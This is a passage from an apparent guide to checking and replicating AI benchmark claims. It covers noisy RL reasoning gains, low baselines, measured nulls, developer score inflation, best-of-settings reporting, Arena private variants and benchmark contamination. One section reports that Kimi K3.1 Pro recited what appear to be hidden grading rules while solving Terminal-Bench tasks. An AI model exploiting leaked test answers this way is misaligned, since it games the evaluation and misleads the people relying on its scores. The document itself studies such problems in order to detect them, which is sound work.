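- **"At least 15 of the 20 gains are real."** If that were false, at least six gains would be unreal, and the fifteenth-smallest p-value could be no smaller than the smallest of those six. The replicator can therefore multiply the fifteenth-smallest p-value by six and treat the result as an ordinary p-value. Alongi and colleagues cite work by Benjamini and Heller on this kind of claim, for repeated studies of one effect.

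If the replicator only wants to estimate what share of the card's gains is real, no correction to the individual tests is necessary, but the success rate needs adjusting for both kinds of error:

real share = (success rate − false-positive rate)/(power − false-positive rate).

If 14 of 20 claims replicate, the estimate is (0.70 − 0.025)/(0.90 − 0.025), or 77%. With only 20 claims, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 95%.

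That interval assumes the claims are independent, but claims from one card concern the same two models and often the same harness, so a single fault could affect many of them. SCORE had a milder version of this problem because some of its papers made several claims. It reported a success rate of 55.1% when counting each claim equally and 49.3% when counting each paper equally. Twenty claims from one card may be good evidence about that card, but they cover only one of the developer's cards and so provide little evidence about the others.

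Correcting for multiple tests can also hide a danger, as Chan argues it did in OpenAI's GPT-4 biology study. When several results concern the same risk, the replicator should combine them into a single test, chosen in advance, and then correct only across separate risks.

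## Inflated gains in research papers: weak baselines and too few runs

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, many papers claimed that reinforcement learning had made small language models much better at mathematics. In this method, a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Many of the trained models are public, so outsiders could re-run the tests. Most of the gains they checked shrank, and several disappeared. Often the original researchers had tested the new model too few times or had scored the starting model below its real ability.

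### Thirty questions and one run

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model's score varies when only the seed for sampling answers changes. They gave nine public models each of three mathematics tests 20 times. AMC 2023 has 40 questions, and AIME 2024, the smallest test, has 30, so one more correct answer on AIME raises the score by 3.3 points.

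On these tests, scores for the same model varied by 5 to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues call these figures standard deviations, but they are more likely the gaps between a model's best and worst runs, because the standard deviation on a 30-question test can't exceed 9.1 points if the answers vary independently. In their later tests, with ten runs per model, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was usually between 3 and 7 points.

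That is still large compared with most reported gains. Many of the papers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill), a small model trained on R1's worked solutions. It averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation of the score to 1.5 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. The papers they examined had used between 1 and 64.

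Averaging more runs doesn't remove score differences caused by the set-up. Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers moved them by up to 8 points. Ten-run averages from five groups of computers would typically spread over about 4 points by chance, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the larger differences between computers.

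In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by averaging scores over 64 answers per question. When they repeated a test with identical settings, scores changed by at most 1.4 points. Using another public version of the AIME questions, which handled the diagrams differently, changed scores by up to 3.9 points. On the multiple-choice test GPQA Diamond, moving the correct answer from the first position usually lowered scores by more than 5 points. Some public harnesses always put the correct answer first, so a researcher who tested a new model that way and copied the baseline's score from a harness that shuffles the options could report a 5-point gain for a method that has no effect.

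### What the re-runs found

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models in one harness, with ten runs on the AIME and AMC tests and three on the others. The most striking case was Open-RS, three models that Dang and Ngo trained from R1-Distill for about $42. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) reported that one version scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at 44.6%.

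The table compares the published gains with the re-runs. All scores are percentages. The published scores come from Dang and Ngo, with two exceptions. Light-R1's scores come from the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took STILL-3's final score from its developers and reported it in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

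| Model and test | Published: baseline, trained | Published gain | Re-run: baseline, trained | Re-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3, AIME 2024 | 28.8, 46.7 | 17.9 | 28.7, 29.7 | 1.0 |
| Open-RS2, AMC 2023 | 62.9, 80.0 | 17.1 | 71.5, 73.0 | 1.5 |
| Open-RS1, OlympiadBench | 43.3, 52.4 | 9.1 | 52.4, 53.2 | 0.8 |
| Light-R1-7B, AIME 2024 | 55.5, 59.1 | 3.6 | 52.3, 53.0 | 0.7 |
| STILL-3, AIME 2024 | 28.8, 39.3 | 10.5 | 28.7, 34.7 | 6.0 |
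| DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | 28.8, 43.1 | 14.3 | 28.7, 37.0 | 8.3 |

The table leaves out most of the smaller published gains, and not all of those shrank when re-run. Open-RS2's gain on AIME 2024, for example, rose from 1.2 points in the paper to 2.6 in the re-run.

The Open-RS gains disappeared for a different reason on each benchmark. On AIME 2024, the published baseline was right, but the trained model's score was 17 points too high. On OlympiadBench, the trained model's score was about right, but the baseline was 9 points too low. On AMC 2023, the baseline was too low and the trained model's score was too high, each by 7 to 9 points.

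Dang and Ngo took their baseline scores from other papers. Each of their own models' scores on the two small tests corresponds to a whole number of questions (46.7% is 14 out of 30, and 80.0% is 32 out of 40). Hochlehnert and colleagues list Open-RS as averaging 32 runs, but six such averages would almost never all come out whole, so the scores probably come from single runs. Dang and Ngo also tracked test scores during training and published versions saved after 50 or 100 steps, around the time those scores peaked, which risks inflating the reported scores through the winner's curse.

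Luck in a single run is still unlikely to explain all of the 46.7%, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the re-run average. The re-run result seems reliable, because Tu and colleagues averaged 32 runs in a different set-up and got 30.9%.

Tu and colleagues re-measured 14 published scores, and six came out higher. On AIME 2024, however, six of seven scores fell, and the average across all seven dropped by 5.2 points. AceReason-Nemotron-14B, whose developers had averaged 64 runs, lost only 1.3 points. Tu and colleagues caution that some developers had used different settings or ways of averaging, so the differences reflect both how sensitive scores are to the test and how much developers had overstated them.

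Readers can also draw overly harsh conclusions from the re-runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for STILL-3, and one of their charts compares the methods' average scores with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs. But an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so it may well be real on those 30 questions. The gain is weak evidence of a general improvement, because it is one of dozens of comparisons and STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025. The same calculation for Open-RS3's gain gives a 95% interval from −3 to 5 points, which clearly excludes the reported 17.9.

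### Gains that survived

DeepScaleR kept 58% of its published gain on AIME 2024. It also gained 8.0 points on AIME 2025, a newer set of questions, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on one test. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider DeepScaleR the only robust improvement among the methods that started from R1-Distill.

Reinforcement learning did more for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. A method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 64.3% to 79.4%. But the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the model, which anyone could download, scored 82.9%. Whether Oat-Zero's 15-point gain counts as an advance therefore depends on which model a user would otherwise choose.

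Some of these gains did not carry over to newer questions. LIMR, another method applied to the same base model, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025. Open Reasoner Zero was an exception, beating the instruction-trained version of its base model on five of six tests, including both AIME tests.

Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, held up best. OpenThinker, trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, beat its starting model on all six tests, including by 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025. Its successor, OpenThinker2, scored much higher on the AIME tests but lower than OpenThinker on three others. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that OpenThinker2's developers chose the training data to suit the tests they reported.

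This doesn't establish that supervised training is the better method. OpenThinker started from a model that scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and learned from a much stronger model. R1-Distill had already received that kind of training before anyone applied reinforcement learning, so the easier improvements may already have been made.

### Seven papers with low starting scores

In spring 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning worked even with almost no useful feedback. One, *Spurious Rewards*, improved a model's mathematics score by rewarding its answers at random. Another used a single training problem. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven such papers with the developers' official figures and with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the starting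 scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correct starting score.

The table shows the trained model's published MATH500 score minus the starting score that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. The published scores for the second row come from *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the analysis.

| Claim | Published: start, finish | Published gain | Start measured elsewhere | Remaining gain |
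|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 49%, 70% | 21.4 points | 64.3% | about 6 points |
| One training problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0%, 73.6% | 37.6 points | 51.7% | 21.9 points |

The second remaining gain is less certain than it looks. The 51.7% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, which is more than random variation in the answers to 500 questions can easily explain. Something about the base model's behaviour or the set-up must have changed between runs.

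Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary faults in the tests of the starting models: an unsuitable temperature, a short limit on answer length, a prompt that did not show the required format, or a harness that did not count correct answers written in another form. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write its answers in the form the harness accepts, which raises the score without improving the model's mathematics. A user could get the same benefit by changing the prompt. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the gain in one of the seven papers disappeared when the starting model used the standard answer format.

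### Would a better harness have raised both scores?

The subtraction in the table uses a starting score from one harness and a final score from another. In an online discussion of the analysis, a reader objected that a better harness might add 15 points to both models' scores, which would leave the published gain unchanged. Testing both models in the same harness would show whether this is true. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu agreed that such a test would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' authors had not released the trained weights.

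The same reader had also doubted the 64.3% baseline, because the developer's figure for the 7-billion-parameter base model was 55.4%. That figure turned out to be for the full MATH test, not its 500-question subset. Two other papers reported 63.6% and 64.8% for the model on the subset. The reader concluded that the seven papers' evidence was too weak to support their claims, but not that the claims were false.

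Other results make it unlikely that a better harness would have helped both models equally. *Spurious Rewards* reports that the same starting model reached about 78% when trained with correct rewards instead of random ones. If a better harness added 15 points, that model would score about 93%. But Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, and these scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. The better harness therefore probably helped the untrained model most. The three models used different methods, so this is only indirect evidence.

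It also suggests that correct rewards produce a real gain of about 12 to 15 points on this test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu's main point holds either way: if better test settings alone can produce most of an improvement, that improvement is poor evidence that training taught the model to reason.

A later paper, *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026), tested several of these surprising claims on different models and kinds of task. Training with one example or with inaccurate rewards worked mainly when the model could already solve the problems if given several attempts. On harder tasks, the model learned little from these techniques, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked. The effects can therefore be real, but they don't generalise as the headlines suggested.

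Contamination may explain part of the pattern. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, and found that only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. They recommend testing several model families. *Spurious Rewards* had already reported that rewards unrelated to correctness often failed to help models outside the Qwen family.

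### Testing an unchanged model against itself

A replicator can measure how large a gain appears when nothing has changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, call this a *measured null*. They run the untrained model several times through the same tests as the trained one and treat any differences between the untrained model's scores as noise. A reported gain is credible only if it is clearly larger than this noise.

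Suppose a paper reports a gain of two questions, or 6.7 points, on AIME 2024. If R1-Distill were run twice with no changes, the second score would be at least that much higher than the first about 23% of the time. If each score were instead an average of 32 runs, this would almost never happen, because the standard deviation of the difference would be only 1.2 points.

Formulas can give the same answer when their assumptions hold, but they can miss noise from the computer system. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems. Even at temperature zero, it appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and to learn six others. The main cause was the server handling requests in batches, which can slightly change the calculations. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4. When Xu and colleagues drew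 128 answers per problem instead of one, the model appeared to lose one problem and learn none.

Evaluating the null once isn't enough either. Researchers sometimes look for new abilities by counting the problems that a model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. The untrained Qwen model failed 25 competition problems in all 128 attempts, then solved seven of them when tested again. It solved each of the seven only once, so requiring two correct answers seemed to eliminate these false gains.

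But Xu and colleagues had retested the untrained model at the start of every training experiment, which gave them 11 evaluations and 110 ordered pairs to compare. Across these pairs, the unchanged model still appeared to gain 5.8% of the problems it had previously failed, even under the stricter rule. One of the self-training methods had scored 4.8%, so its apparent gains were no larger than noise. With only four evaluations, the estimated noise ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. They needed nine evaluations to get reliably within 2 percentage points of the estimate from all 11.

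Repeating a test also changed the interpretation of a safety result. Xu and colleagues gave the model 50 mildly harmful requests, four times each, before and after training it on its own majority answers. They ran the test three times on the same saved models. The refusal rate fell by 1.5 percentage points in the first run, 11.5 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The second result was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 19.6 points, and on its own could have supported a published claim that self-training makes models less safe.

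The three runs' results are compatible with one another, so the significant one wasn't necessarily a fluke. Their average is a drop of 4.5 points, which the test was too small to detect reliably. It had 80% power only for changes of at least about 9 to 12 points. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was probably smaller than about 11 points. A better test would need more requests rather than more answers to each.

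Results on a test of general knowledge were similarly unstable. After the same training, the model gained 10.6 points in the first run, 2.0 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The untrained model's score ranged from 55.0% to 64.5%, so a low baseline score could account for most of the largest gain.

A measured null measures only noise in the test. It can't reveal a badly chosen temperature, because an unchanged model tested ten times at that temperature will score consistently low. It also doesn't measure variation between training runs. When Xu and colleagues repeated the majority-answer training with three seeds, accuracy on AIME problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Training on a stronger model's solutions raised accuracy by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points, which fits the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning held up well.

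### Checks to make before spending compute

A reader can find many of these problems from a paper and its published files, without running a model.

- Look up the starting model's score in its developer's release and in independent tests. If the paper's figure is several points lower, recalculate the gain from the higher one, and treat the result as a rough estimate because the harnesses may differ.
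- Multiply each score by the number of questions. If every result is a whole number, the researchers probably ran the test once. On a 30-question test, a gain of less than about 13 points between two single runs could easily be noise.
- Compare the temperature, prompt, number of attempts and answer limit for the two models. In *Phantom Gains*, the most effective training method at first appeared to do the most damage, because it made the model write longer answers and the share that the limit cut off rose from 16.5% to 65.3%.
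- Find out how the researchers chose which saved version to report, and whether they used the test scores to do so.
- See whether the gain also appears on a newer test and in another family of models.
- Check whether the researchers released the trained weights and the individual answers. With the answers, a replicator can correct scoring errors cheaply. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes with all 8,124 answers, the training logs and the code as it stood before the main run. Its weights are not available, but retraining takes only about 5.5 hours on one graphics processor. For a larger model, missing weights could make the gain too expensive to check.

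## Developers' announced scores against outside measurements

Outsiders usually can't retrain a company's model, but several organisations run popular benchmarks themselves and publish the scores, which anyone can compare with those the developer announced. Two such comparisons reached different conclusions.

Epoch AI ran the science test GPQA Diamond on one model from each of eight developers. Its scores differed from the announced ones by at most 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. It concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

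SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) was less favourable to developers. In this research fellowship project, Sam Donahue paired developers' scores with outside evaluators' scores for the same model and benchmark, giving 194 pairs. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers.

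### How the two comparisons matched their scores

For each developer, Epoch AI chose the best model it had already tested. It took most of the announced scores from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. For Mistral Large 2407, it used another evaluator's score that Mistral had endorsed. It ran the models with its own standard setup instead of each developer's settings.

Each of these checks was fairly weak. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so an announced score had to be about 4 to 6 points off to differ significantly. If every developer had added 5 points, each check would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. Averaging across the eight models gives better evidence. The announced scores were 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's on average, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to 2.5 if the errors are independent, so an average inflation of 5 points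 is very unlikely for these models on this test.

SPAR took its scores from three existing databases instead of running tests. A language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across the databases, and the project repeated the matching three times when the first match was doubtful. According to *How We Built This*, SPAR then graded each pair by whether the model, benchmark version and test method were all the same. A pair could stay in the data even if one of these was uncertain.

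The project lists its own flaws. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both developers and outside sources, and a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, verified the matches. An internal audit found 27 problems. The serious ones included a bias towards the reasoning versions of models, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and arbitrary limits for excluding outliers. If the matching paired a developer's score for a reasoning version with an outside score for the ordinary version, the gap would not show whether the developer had reported honestly.

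SPAR's example of a matched pair is MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% in its developer's test and 83.5% in an outside one. SPAR calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average. The gap is far below the 5.0-point average, but it may be near the median. The width of the interval implies that individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and SPAR reports that they skew upwards, so a minority of very large gaps probably accounts for much of the average.

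Both findings may be right. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, which leaves relatively little room for testers to run it differently, and Epoch AI looked only at leading models. On more complicated tests, a developer and an outsider can use different tools, time limits and token limits, and the developer usually knows better how to get the best results from its own model. Some of the 5.0 points may reflect that knowledge rather than exaggeration.

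### Accurate scores and inaccurate gains

Neither project measured the inflation of gains, which can differ from the inflation of the individual scores. Google announced 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic announced 74.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, a difference of 11.5 points. Epoch AI measured slightly lower scores for both models, but the difference was almost the same, at 11.6 points. For Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, the difference was 21.2 points in the announced scores but 15.7 in Epoch AI's, because the higher announced score was above Epoch AI's measurement and the lower one was below it. Chance could explain this 5.5-point change, but testing either score alone would not have revealed it.

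An overstatement of 5 points, like SPAR's average, would leave the gains intact if it applied equally to every model.

Matched pairs also cannot reveal two problems. If test questions leaked into a model's training data, the leak raises the outsider's score as much as the developer's. A developer may also report accurate scores but only for the benchmarks on which its model did best.

### The best score over several settings

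When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its results page included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Effort is how much a model reasons before answering, and Astra has six settings for it. If all six worked equally well, reporting the best result would raise the score by about 1.3 standard errors through luck alone. OpenAI appears to have used the same rule for GPT-5.6 Sol, so much of this increase should cancel out in Astra's gain over Sol.

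Benchmark makers also report the best of several scores. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports each model at its best effort level, but the score at every level is an average of five runs, so luck inflates the best score less.

The harness made a much larger difference than the effort level on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on its semi-private games:

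| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI announced the 99.9% score about five weeks after explaining the difference in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's settings keep the reasoning and summarise old material. OpenAI argues that this matches how people use its models in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

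ARC Prize accepts two kinds of test and plans to publish both results for future models. One uses a standard harness that gives every model the same minimal interface, so the models can be compared. The other measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, while Astra's did not. With both models in the standard harness, the gain is 55 points.

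The gain with OpenAI's settings for both models is probably somewhere in between. On the public games, those settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. If they also roughly tripled its score on the semi-private games, Sol would reach about 22% and Astra's gain would be about 77 points. A replicator would have to run Sol on the semi-private games with those settings to find out. Either way, Astra is clearly much better than Sol at this test.

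The same table gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2%. According to TNW, Nvidia later built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. A harness built for one model isn't a fair comparison either, but the result suggests that Astra's lead over Opus 5 also depends heavily on the software around the models.

OpenAI kept changing its figures after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, stayed at 97.6%. The score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, so Astra's lead went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. These scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, so the first change would amount to four problems.

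Other changes affected both models at once. The reported hallucination rates fell from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for Sol, then returned to the original figures. With the lower rates, Astra's gain over Sol shrank slightly, from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points, but its relative reduction in errors rose from 66% to 79%.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that its changes were fixes to give the best estimate. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that companies re-run tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. They also noted that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI wasn't surprised by late changes but wanted developers to explain them.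 A replicator should save a dated copy of the announcement before planning a study around it.

### Choosing among private variants

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private variants of a model and could then publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

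*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much luck alone could change a rating by submitting the same model to LMArena twice under different names. The two copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise, so the objection doesn't answer the criticism.

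The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. For Singh and colleagues' simulation, the main text gives a benefit of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, and the summary of findings gives about 100 points from testing 10. LMArena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' ratings vary. In its own simulation, which used real votes, the benefit was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

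A rough calculation supports LMArena's view that luck adds little to the best variant's score. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score's standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 13 points by chance. That gain corresponds to an expected win rate of 52% instead of 50%.

Larger benefits require variants that really differ. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good argument if the variant is better in general, but it may only be better at winning Arena votes. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language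 model judge, so the result may not carry over to the Arena itself.

The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply skipped the central point, that companies could hide their weaker variants' scores. LMArena has since said that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive after release. Those votes are a replication only if LMArena counts them separately. If it combines them with 3,000 pre-release votes, about 60% of the advantage the chosen variant gained by luck remains.

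### A released model that differs from the tested one

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released o3 the following April and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

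Several things differed between OpenAI's test and Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing per problem, and notes that OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch AI on 290. OpenAI's announcement also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Elliot Glazer, writing for Epoch AI, said that nobody there knew what the higher scores meant, and that the public almost certainly couldn't get such performance from the model.

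The model also changed between the preview and the release. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the change, and that the released product did not offer the preview's level of computing. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the preview scored 76% with less computing and 88% with more. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

At high effort, the released model returned answers to 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this figure off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model finished first were easier. A replicator who dropped the missing answers could have wrongly concluded that the released model matched the preview.

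The released o3 was still a real advance. If the older models' 2% is a fair baseline, it gained about 8 points, roughly a third of the 23 OpenAI announced. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch AI did not explain OpenAI's access to the problems when it first announced the partnership.

Outsiders with access to only the released version can't replicate the announced gain itself, but they can test whether the same claim holds for the model customers get.

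### Choosing which benchmarks to announce

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Only a few, including GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, were widely used.

When a benchmark appears in only one release, outsiders have no published score from another release to compare it with. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use highlighted benchmarks more as flexible marketing material than as standard measurements. The counts alone don't prove that developers choose benchmarks because their models score well on them. A company may build its own test because models have nearly solved the public ones, or because it serves a particular kind of customer.

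Announcing only the best results can mislead readers even when every announced gain is real. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one on average over 30 benchmarks, but its true gain varies between them with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer announces only the ten largest gains, they will average about 4 points, and all ten could replicate perfectly even though the model is no better overall.

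OpenAI's page for Astra included some unflattering results. Astra beat Sol by 23 points on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, but by only 0.3 points on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests from the outside evaluator Artificial Analysis. Such composites, preferably ones the developer doesn't control, give readers some protection against selective reporting. But they can also hide large improvements. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, while its results on several other tests got worse.

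### Detecting leaked questions

To test for contamination, researchers can write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty, then give a model both sets. A model that memorised the old answers should do worse on the new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger drops. Leading models showed little or no drop.

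Two tests must match in difficulty for their scores to be comparable. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro and zero on the newer DeepSWE, and suggests contamination as one reason. But DeepSWE may just be harder, which could also explain the gap.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) matched tasks more closely, using 89 DeepSWE tasks and a modified version of each from MaxxBench, a test that changes the requirements or the starting code.

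| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi's lead | 8.0 points | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |

Both scores fell a long way, but Kimi's lead shrank by only 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance with 89 tasks. The modified tasks may also be somewhat harder for any model. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity, the researchers would need to test a model that had certainly never seen the original tasks.

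*BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated cases from SWE-bench Verified and found that the ten leading systems lost up to 11.8% of their scores. The seven that used Claude 4 models all lost between 8% and 11%. If two systems each lose 10% of their scores, an 8-point gain from one to the other shrinks only to 7.2 points.

Leaked answers inflate a gain more when only the new model has seen them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for this on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where hidden tests grade a model's work in a computer terminal. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden grading rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. One task asked for a harmonisation in the style of Bach, and the newer model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, although the instructions contained none of them. An automatic judge made the counts, so they are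 approximate.

The same work found stronger evidence in base models. After answering a question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then marked every reproduced question as wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6% and DeepSeek's from 78.0% to 76.5%, which turned ERNIE's 7-point lead into an 8-point deficit.

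This correction is too harsh as an estimate of ability, because a model could have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. It lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, but these figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the questions it had not reproduced, against 92% of those it had. A replicator could instead drop the leaked questions for both models. That may be too lenient, since a model can have memorised questions that it didn't happen to recite.

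Where the training data are public, they can also be searched for test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of MMLU's questions in one large public collection of web text. This shows that a model could have seen the questions, but not how much they raised its score. Some developers now screen their own tests. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation from its headline SWE-bench results for Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone replicating those results needs the list of excluded problems.

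### DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks fixed in advance

An evaluator can guard against selective reporting and leaks by choosing the benchmarks before seeing results and keeping some questions private. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, took this approach with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights.

In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. It ran the model on cloud GPUs with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out configuration errors.

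| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (non-public) | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench, translating software (non-public) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| FrontierScience, science | 74% | 72% | +2 |
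| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | 96% | 94% | +2 |
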